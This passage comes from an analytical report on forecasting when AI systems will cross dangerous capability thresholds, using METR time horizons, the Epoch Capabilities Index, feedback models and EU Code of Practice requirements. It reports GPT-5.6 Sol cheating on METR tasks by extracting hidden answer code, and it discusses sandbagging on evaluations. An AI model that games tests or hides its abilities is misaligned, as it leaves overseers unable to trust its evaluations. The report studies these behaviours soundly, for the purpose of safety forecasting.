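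Cotra's January 2026 forecasts already allowed for faster progress, but she soon called them too conservative. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, so reaching her median required only one more doubling in almost eleven months.

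METR extends the trend as an exponential curve because, up to March 2025, this fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that rises faster than exponentially. An S-curve would eventually flatten, but the data can't show where until growth slows. Measurement is also becoming a problem. METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its January collection had 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and it had measured human times for only 5 of them. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on the longest tasks as illegitimate. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

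### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. A model that solves half of a very hard test ranks above one that solves half of an easy test. As old tests become too easy, Epoch AI can add harder ones without starting a new scale. This is why Anterola and colleagues preferred the index to METR's horizon for their threshold on AI research. They also cite evidence that the index's slope doesn't depend much on which tests it includes.

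The index has been rising faster than before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. METR examined Anthropic's own version of the index and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), estimated that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

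Suppose danger begins 30 points above the score of today's best model. At the baseline of 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for Anthropic, AI would cross that threshold in 22 months. At 1.9 times that rate, it would take a little under 12 months, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 15 months.

The 30 points are invented, because nobody has shown at what score a model becomes dangerous. A deeper problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Ten points at the top of the index might be a much larger or smaller improvement than ten points in the middle. The chart could therefore show a straight line while the abilities that matter are accelerating, or show an acceleration that isn't real.

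Epoch AI now calculates its index with a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified error ranges for each score (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). These ranges would help a forecaster set the starting level, but they can't help determine the level at which danger begins.

### A simulation with feedback

The AI Futures Project's simulation comes closer to filling the climate model's role than any other candidate. It starts from assumed growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers. At each step, it estimates how much research people and their AI systems can do, how much that research improves AI, and how much more research the improved AI can do in the next step. The group uses METR's time horizon to judge how close AI is to automating coding. The simulation produces dates for milestones such as the automated coder.

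Like an emulator, the simulation can be run many times with different parameter values to give an exceedance probability for each date. FaIR's developers could check their parameter sets against past temperatures, but the most important parameters in the AI simulation describe events that have barely begun, so the group has to choose them largely by judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland put different values into the same model and get different dates, but readers can at least see which assumptions the two disagree about. A METR researcher has also published a simplified version, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

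Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how such a model links research speed to AI progress. She asks how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a factor of three, for a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still contributes a factor of three, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

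Improving algorithms requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if only labour grows, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with its square root. Tripling that speed would then require nine times the labour. She raises her rough estimate to ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

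This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour counted for a third of the result and experiments for two thirds, the first step would need 27 times the labour instead of nine. Nobody has measured the split well, and in the simulation a similar choice affects every later year.

### Counting models above a computing threshold

Forecasts of how many AI models will exceed a given amount of training computation are the closest existing match to climate practice, because they give a range for a specific numerical level and date. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). The lower level comes from the European Union's AI Act, and the higher one from a US export rule that the government withdrew in 2025.

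Kumar and Manning first estimated how much computing power would be available for all AI work. They set aside the part for training, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Finally, they counted the models above the compute threshold. Their range for 10²⁶, 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, can easily be turned into an exceedance probability. If the forecast is lognormal, its median is √(45 × 148), or about 82 models, and its log standard deviation is about 0.36. The chance of more than 100 such models by that date is then about 29%.

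In 2025, Epoch AI similarly projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030. Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 falls between those two figures.

A physical input like this is easier to forecast than a capability. An operation in 2028 will be the same as an operation in 2024, so nobody has to revise the scale. Chips also take time to make and install, and they leave records in sales, imports and electricity use. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, and that 72% of the world's capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States. A forecaster looking two years ahead can count many of the data centres already under construction. The amount of computing power that exists also sets a firm limit on how much companies can use to train models.

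The upper end of each forecast's range is about three times the lower end, and Kumar and Manning think their central estimates are probably too low because their database misses some models. Companies don't always publish how much computation they used, so the final count will also depend partly on estimates. A collapse in investment could make both forecasts wrong.

The larger limitation is that forecasting the number of training operations is like forecasting emissions rather than temperature. Algorithms improve each year, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2028 should be more capable than one trained with the same number in 2024. A forecaster can therefore predict fairly well when models will pass the computing threshold without knowing what those models will be able to do.

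### A worked crossing calculation

The task time horizon is the easiest candidate to turn into a full exceedance probability. As an illustration, suppose that the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and that the doubling time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 months, close to METR's trend since 2023, and a log standard deviation of 0.35. There is then an 80% chance that the doubling time is between 2.6 and 6.3 months.

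Nobody knows what horizon would be dangerous, so we can try two levels. A 160-hour task takes a person four full working weeks, and a 1,600-hour task takes most of a working year. Getting from 16 hours to a level L takes log₂(L/16) doublings. Dividing 12 months by that number gives the longest doubling time that still reaches the level within a year. The chance of reaching the level within a year is then the chance that the true doubling time is that short or shorter.

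| Step | Danger at 160 hours | Danger at 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | log₂ 10 = 3.32 | log₂ 100 = 6.64 |
| Slowest doubling time that crosses in 12 months | 12/3.32 = 3.61 months | 12/6.64 = 1.81 months |
| Distance from the median, in standard deviations | ln(3.61/4)/0.35 = −0.29 | ln(1.81/4)/0.35 = −2.27 |
| Chance of crossing within 12 months | 39% | 1% |

A forecaster who thinks the two levels are equally likely would average the results and get 0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.20. Repeating the calculation for other periods produces the whole curve.

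| Chance of crossing within | Danger at 160 hours | Danger at 1,600 hours | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 12 months | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| 24 months | 95% | 39% | 67% |
| 36 months | over 99% | 81% | 90% |

The 20% is an average of two cases, one in which a crossing within a year is quite likely and one in which it is very unlikely, so it describes neither well. Kopp and colleagues would call this ambiguity, and reporting "1% to 39%, depending on where danger begins" would be more informative.

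Uncertainty about where danger begins affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the measured trend. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 104 to 158 days, or 3.4 to 5.2 months. Using each end of that interval as the median, with the same spread, gives a 15% to 56% chance of crossing a 160-hour threshold and a 0.1% to 3% chance of crossing a 1,600-hour threshold. Crossing 1,600 hours on the fastest trend (3%) is therefore far less likely than crossing 160 hours on the slowest (15%).

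The example probably understates the problem because it considers only two possible danger levels. With a steady doubling time of 4 months, AI reaches a horizon of 160 hours in 13 months and 1,600 hours in 27. If danger begins at 16,000 hours, about eight working years, the crossing is 40 months away. METR finds that horizons differ greatly between fields, so a model's horizon in biology might be much shorter or longer than its horizon in software. More test results would narrow the estimate of the trend, but estimating the danger level requires other evidence, such as laboratory trials of what people can do with models whose horizons are known.

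The starting level can matter just as much. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding these attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. In the worked example, starting from 11.3 hours lowers the chance of passing 160 hours within a year to 24%, starting from 71 hours raises it to over 99%, and starting from 270 hours means the model has already passed the threshold.

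The example's spread, a log standard deviation of 0.35, is also a judgement. It allows for a change of pace, which is hard to estimate from past data. METR's interval corresponds to a log standard deviation of only about 0.11, because it reflects uncertainty about the past trend. Using that spread would lower the chance of passing 160 hours within a year from 39% to 17%.

### Adding scenarios

To add scenarios, a forecaster gives the doubling time a separate distribution for each assumed path of progress. These three are again illustrative.

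In the slower scenario, the median doubling time returns to its long-run average of 7 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a reason to expect this. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and the boost from that growth should fade once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of their total computing costs. In the continued scenario, the median stays at 4 months. In the AI-accelerated scenario, it falls to 2 months, based on METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The spread is wider in this scenario because METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

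| Scenario | Median doubling time | Log standard deviation | Danger at 160 hours | Danger at 1,600 hours | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 7 months | 0.35 | 3% | under 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Continued | 4 months | 0.35 | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| AI-accelerated | 2 months | 0.50 | 88% | 42% | 65% |

All the percentages are for a crossing within 12 months. A company that weights the two danger levels equally and uses the 15% cut-off from the earlier cost-loss example should build the safeguard in the continued and AI-accelerated scenarios but not in the slower one. If it gives the scenarios probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, its overall chance of a crossing is about 27%, most of which comes from the AI-accelerated scenario.

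An AI company needs the separate figures because it can decide how much of its own research to hand over to AI. A government preparing for whatever the industry does needs both those figures and the overall chance.

The AI-accelerated scenario is the least certain, partly because its doubling time may not stay constant. Cotra thinks that acceleration could compound, with each better model shortening the time to the next. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI's horizon reaches 160 hours after 12 months, instead of 13 with a constant doubling time. That difference would be hard to detect in a year of noisy measurements. The horizon reaches 1,600 hours after 20 months instead of 27, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon.

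## Why is there no stable model linking AI inputs to dangerous capabilities?

The link between AI inputs and abilities keeps changing, whereas the physics of how CO2 traps heat stays the same. A given amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year, and those models now help researchers find the next improvement. The best models also reach the top scores on tests of their ability, sometimes within months, and few tests come close to measuring danger. Companies may also speed up or slow down in response to a forecast. Climate forecasters face milder versions of these problems, so the main question is how far ahead forecasters can predict AI capabilities before these problems make the predictions useless.

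### The pace of progress has changed

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether the pace of progress changed on four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the trend before reasoning models appeared in 2024 would have missed both the jump and the faster growth.

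The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

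METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

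METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. This makes climate scenarios harder to copy, because a scenario that specified only the path of training computation would look the same with or without the speed-up.

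Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

The public chart is also consistent with a milder acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws it with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and this also fits well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be consistent with a jump and no other change, but that the scores of unreleased models are evidence against this. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

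How much AI contributed is even less certain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. Both explanations can be right if AI's contribution grew during the year.

The acceleration surprised people who study AI progress full-time. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before.

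### AI that speeds up AI research

Climate models include feedbacks too. As the planet warms, for example, ice melts and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight. Scientists can study that process separately and put it into a model. In AI research, better models speed up the work of building still better ones, and researchers have only just begun to measure by how much.

A simple calculation shows why the strength of this feedback matters. Call the progress Anthropic made in a typical year before October 2025 one "normal year". Suppose progress now runs at twice that rate, and the rate doubles again with every k normal years of further progress:

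speed = 2 × 2^(A/k)

A is the amount of progress made from now on, measured in normal years of progress. The table compares two strengths of feedback against a constant speed and an immediate return to the old rate.

| Assumption | Progress after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed returns to the old rate | 0.5 normal years | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Speed stays at twice the old rate | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
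| Speed doubles every 4 normal years | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Speed doubles every 2 normal years | 1.2 | 3.4 | no limit |

In the last row, the formula gives infinite progress after about 17 months. Real progress would hit a limit first, such as the supply of chips, but the formula can't show where. After six months, the three rows without a slowdown differ by only 0.2 normal years. We could hardly tell them apart using noisy test scores, but their results after two years are very different.

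Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound but also describes an opposing force. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it grows too slowly, progress will drift back towards the first row.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI is more cautious in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind these increases because research has many potential bottlenecks.

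Staff impressions are a poor guide to the size of the speed-up. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. People may still misjudge their own speed, though, which is a good reason to discount the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

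### Tests that become too easy

By the time of METR's February progress report, the best models had nearly saturated the task collection that METR had enlarged only a month earlier, leaving too few tasks they could not solve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a reliable upper limit on its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

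In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which answers part of the earlier doubt. But for the roughly nine months between February and November, enough time for two doublings at METR's four-month pace, forecasters had to rely on a set of tasks that was becoming too easy.

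ARC-AGI-3 lost its range even faster. The test puts AI systems in simple puzzle games without explaining the rules or goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | not given |
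| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. Changing the setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, while two months of development raised the standard score by only 8. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the standard result for September, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares it with the result on OpenAI's setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the perfect score in November.

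An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score in July after OpenAI changed two settings, which let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game on the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. A forecaster who mixed results from different setups could mistake a change of settings for a large gain in ability.

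Climate scientists replace instruments too, but they can run the old and new ones side by side and compare the readings. METR can do much the same by testing old models on new tasks. It is harder to make the scale even, so that each tenfold increase in time horizon is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

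The best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this flat stretch can't explain the later acceleration. But longer tasks may have flat stretches too, and a model could cross one quickly without becoming much more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a temperature reading, an AI system's test score can depend on whether the system detects that it is being tested. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that developers can train a model on worked examples to bring out its true ability. This doesn't work for abilities that humans lack, because nobody can write the examples.

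Any chance that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, makes a negative test result less reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test detects the ability 90% of the time when the model doesn't sandbag. A negative result then lowers the chance to 2.4%. If a model with the ability would hide it 30% of the time, the chance after a negative result is 8.5%, more than three times as high.

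Evaluators can look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in a model's written reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5. This check is useful while models still write out their reasoning, but a model could sandbag without mentioning it.

A model can also fail a test because the testers haven't found the best way to use it, so only a successful test settles whether it has the ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common kind of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

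### Test scores and real danger

In the virology trial, AI gave far less practical help than forecasters had expected from written tests. Ramez Naam argues that the same gap exists in AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimates from test scores that the best AI in September should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The estimate falls to about 12 minutes when based on OpenAI's records of its researchers' real work, and to about 9 minutes when based on Google's.

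When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the test-based figure is 33 times OpenAI's, down from 133, and 41 times Google's, down from 177. He also converted the test-based figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index himself, rather than using direct measurements by METR.

Another objection to the 12-minute figure is that real work includes impossible tasks. If AI cannot do a quarter of the requests, perhaps because a file is missing, it can't reach 80% success at any task length, so the figure may understate what AI can do on feasible tasks. But people who want to misuse AI will also face missing information and failed attempts, so tests without these obstacles probably overstate the danger at a given score.

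Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only a quarter of those that required complex code for running models. In METR's November update, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

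METR (2026) notes that task time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both double every four months, computer use will reach any given level 21 to 27 months after software does. A dangerous project that needs both would have to wait for computer use, unless a person did that part. It is therefore most useful to extend the trend for whichever ability is holding attackers back, which may be one nobody has tested.

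### Danger without an early sign

Companies hope to see milder, related abilities before a dangerous one appears. Barnett and Thiergart call these precursor capabilities and argue that nobody can guarantee they will come first. A single improvement in training could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A model might also have most of the skills for a dangerous task and learn the missing ones from information a user gives it.

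Even when the precursor comes first, faster progress shortens the warning. Suppose the precursor used to appear six months before the dangerous ability, and a company tests its models every four months. At least one test will fall within the warning period. If progress doubles in speed, the warning lasts only three months, and there is a one-in-four chance that no test falls within it. Testing every two months would fix this, but METR says a single measurement of a model's task time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks.

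Barnett and Thiergart argue mainly that a dangerous ability could appear without precursors, and they don't estimate how often this happens. Most complicated abilities probably show partial success at some stage, so a forecaster who sees no early signs can still lower the probability of danger. Lowering it almost to zero would require evidence that the ability in question must develop gradually.

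### When the forecast changes the outcome

A WMO five-year forecast has almost no effect on the temperatures it predicts, but an AI company can respond to a forecast by stopping a training run within days. OpenAI paused training in August, partly because of a possible threshold crossing by Astra, which shows that the prospect of one crossing can delay the next.

Warnings don't always slow companies down. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. At the time, METR was measuring an acceleration at Anthropic. A forecast of fast progress could even cause a race if each company concludes that its rivals are about to pull ahead.

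A forecaster can calculate a forecast that accounts for the reaction to it. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of crossing a threshold within a year if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability p makes the company more careful, which lowers the chance to 0.60 − 0.5p. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, so the forecast would be wrong. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 40%, because 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. If publication instead caused a race that raised the chance to 0.60 + 0.2p, the correct figure would be 75%. Nobody has measured how companies react to forecasts, so a forecaster can't tell whether to publish 40% or 75%.

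Companies may also hide the evidence. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but the private version added that a higher figure was plausible. An outside AI forecaster may therefore not know how capable today's best model is, whereas climate scientists can all use the same public temperature records.

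Climate scientists deal with policy by making it part of the scenario. AI forecasters can copy part of this method, for example by giving one probability if no company deliberately slows down and another if the leading companies pause for six months.

Human decisions are harder to separate out in AI forecasts than in climate forecasts, because they also affect how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. A useful scenario would have to specify how much computing power companies use for training and for experiments, and how much research they hand over to AI. Even then, the effect of each choice would be uncertain, and companies keep most of the relevant data private. AI scenarios can treat the decision to pause separately, but the rest of the forecast can't rely on a fixed physical relationship like the one between CO2 and warming.

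### Why short trends still work

Climate forecasts also rest on judgement. The IPCC, for example, gives less weight to models that warm too fast and allows for errors that its models might share. Disagreement over the Atlantic circulation is as wide as any in AI forecasting. Reliance on judgement and shared errors therefore do not by themselves rule out assigning probabilities in AI forecasting.

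Some simple AI forecasts have done well over about a year, including AI Digest's medians for mathematics and AI research and Pimpale and colleagues' extrapolation for software repairs. Others were badly wrong over the same period, so the successes are encouraging but do not prove that simple forecasting is reliable.

The trend in task time horizons also changes little under a different method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to account for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of four months, that error would shift a predicted crossing by about five months in either direction, whether the crossing is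 one year away or three. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the bias this could introduce remains untested.

A change in the doubling time causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. Suppose a forecaster assumes that horizons double every seven months, but they double every four. After six months the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6, and after two years by a factor of 6. METR's data include a change of roughly this size.

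### How far ahead is too far?

For forecasts about six months ahead, the lack of a stable model calls for caution but doesn't rule out a forecast, provided that the forecast is about a measured ability and the test still has room for higher scores. In the feedback calculation, six months brings as much progress as 0.5 to 1.2 years at the normal rate, a wide but usable range. The largest risks to the forecast are a sudden jump, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and a company's decision to pause.

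For forecasts six months to two years ahead, a trend can support a range of probabilities but not a single figure. One year brings anywhere from 1 to 3.4 years of progress at the normal rate, depending on a feedback effect that nobody has measured well. Forecasters can narrow the range by specifying a scenario, but two careful forecasters could still defend quite different probabilities within it.

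Beyond about two years, the objection invalidates any probability that comes from extending a trend, because the same starting data can lead to modest progress or to a runaway. Experts can still give probabilities for later dates, but these express their judgement, without the support that a climate emulator gives to a forecast for 2050. The boundaries at six months and two years are rough. They depend on the speeds assumed in the calculation and would move closer if AI research kept accelerating.

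These limits are all tighter for a dangerous capability than for a test score. In the earlier crossing calculation, the same trend gave a 39% chance of a crossing within a year if danger began at a horizon of 160 hours, and a 1% chance if it began at 1,600 hours. Within six months, both chances were 1% or less, so a trend can sometimes support the claim that a crossing is unlikely soon. It can do so only if danger doesn't begin much below 160 hours and the tests haven't missed an ability the model already has.

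## What must AI companies already say about when they will cross thresholds?

AI companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have already reached. They must give the estimate to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI, but the public may never see it. OpenAI's public framework and Anthropic's main safety policy give no such dates. The Code lets companies express their estimates as probability distributions, so it is the closest existing requirement to an exceedance probability for dangerous AI.

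### The requirement in the EU Code

The Code, published in July 2025, is a set of commitments that companies can adopt to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign must each write a framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks, and Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires the framework to include timelines. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial online copy of the text.

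A signatory first defines systemic risk tiers, the Code's term for levels of risk from a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must set these tiers in advance and make them measurable. For each risk that has tiers, the company must estimate when it "reasonably foresee[s]" having a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. For example, if its highest-tier model for biological risk is in Tier 2, it must estimate when it expects to have a Tier 3 model. The wording is "have a model", so a model that the company uses only internally appears to count.

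The company can give its estimate as a time range or a probability distribution, and can draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

| Part of the requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Signing the Code | voluntary |
| Estimating when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | required of signatories |
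| Giving probabilities | optional, since a time range is enough |
| Using forecasts made with other companies | optional |
| Stating reasons, assumptions and uncertainties | required |
| Giving the AI Office the unredacted framework | required |
| Publishing a summary of the framework | required only "as necessary" |

Allowing companies to give a time range without a probability is a weakness. A company could write "between 2027 and 2032" without saying whether it is 50% or 95% sure. Nobody could then calculate a Brier score for the forecast, and a government could not compare it with the probability at which a safeguard becomes worth building.

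The event being forecast also changes over time, because once a company reaches Tier 3, its next estimate is for Tier 4. If its framework gives an estimate of "18 months" in two successive years, the company may have moved back its expected date for the same tier, or it may have crossed that tier and started estimating the next.

### Who sees the estimates, and when they change

A company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission that it has a model covered by the systemic-risk rules, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to every update, within five business days of finalising it.

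Signatories must keep the framework, including its timelines, up to date. They must reassess all of it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate. A year is a long time for an AI forecast, because task time horizons grow eightfold in a year if they double every four months.

Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. A company's timeline could shorten just because it had rewritten a tier, much as WMO's 2021 forecast jumped with a new dataset. A good changelog could help the AI Office tell such a revision from a change in how fast the company expects AI to progress.

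The AI Office must protect companies' confidential information. Under the Code, the Office will also treat what companies tell it about future developments as "subject to change". Both provisions should make companies more willing to give honest estimates, but a company could be badly wrong every year without the public finding out.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff to follow the technology. They wrote that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" and recommended a foresight unit. The Office has since become more active. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, including additional questions for companies whose models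 pose systemic risk. In November it gave an advisory forum a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It is not publicly known whether the Office has questioned any company's timelines.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the timeline requirement. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show that they comply in other ways. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

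### A form with blanks for the percentiles

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), released a month after the Code, is written for an imaginary company. Its section "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" has a form for each risk. The company enters the probability that it will develop a model above its current highest tier within a certain number of months. It then fills in the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification, the underlying assumptions and the sources of uncertainty.

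No company has to use this form. METR's November 2025 version keeps the section on timelines and extends the example to cover California's AI safety law. It also adds a warning that METR does not consider the example state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

We can fill in the form for one of METR's example tiers, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. Suppose that in August 2025 a company's best model had the same task time horizon as GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, and that the company used time horizon as a proxy for performance on these projects. The horizon would have to double 1.81 times to reach eight hours. The table uses two possible median doubling times, each with the log standard deviation of 0.35 from the earlier crossing calculation.

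| Blank on the form | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 12 months | 44% | 93% |
| 10th percentile | 8 months | 5 months |
| 50th percentile | 13 months | 7 months |
| 90th percentile | 20 months | 11 months |

Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out six months after GPT-5. A company that had assumed the slower trend would have been surprised, because AI crossed the eight-hour threshold before the 10th percentile of the company's forecast. But METR's new task collection had meanwhile raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. From that higher estimate, the slower trend puts the 10th percentile at about 5 months, so a crossing within six months is less surprising. A company would need to record the version of the test under "underlying assumptions" for anyone to score its forecast fairly.

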